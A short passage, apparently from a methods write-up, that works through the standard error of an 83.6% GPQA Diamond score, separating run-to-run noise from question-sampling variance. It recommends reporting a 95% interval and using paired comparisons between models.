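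The larger standard error also includes variation from the choice of questions. A score of 83.6% on 198 questions has a binomial variance of 6.9. Run-to-run noise accounts for 1.8² = 3.2 of this, which leaves 3.7 for the choice of questions. Adding 0.1, the square of the smaller standard error, and taking the square root gives 1.95 points.

The headline could then be "83.6% on GPQA Diamond (95% interval 79.8 to 87.4), averaged over four prompts with eight runs each". Readers comparing another model with this one should do a paired comparison using the published grades instead of checking whether the two intervals overlap.
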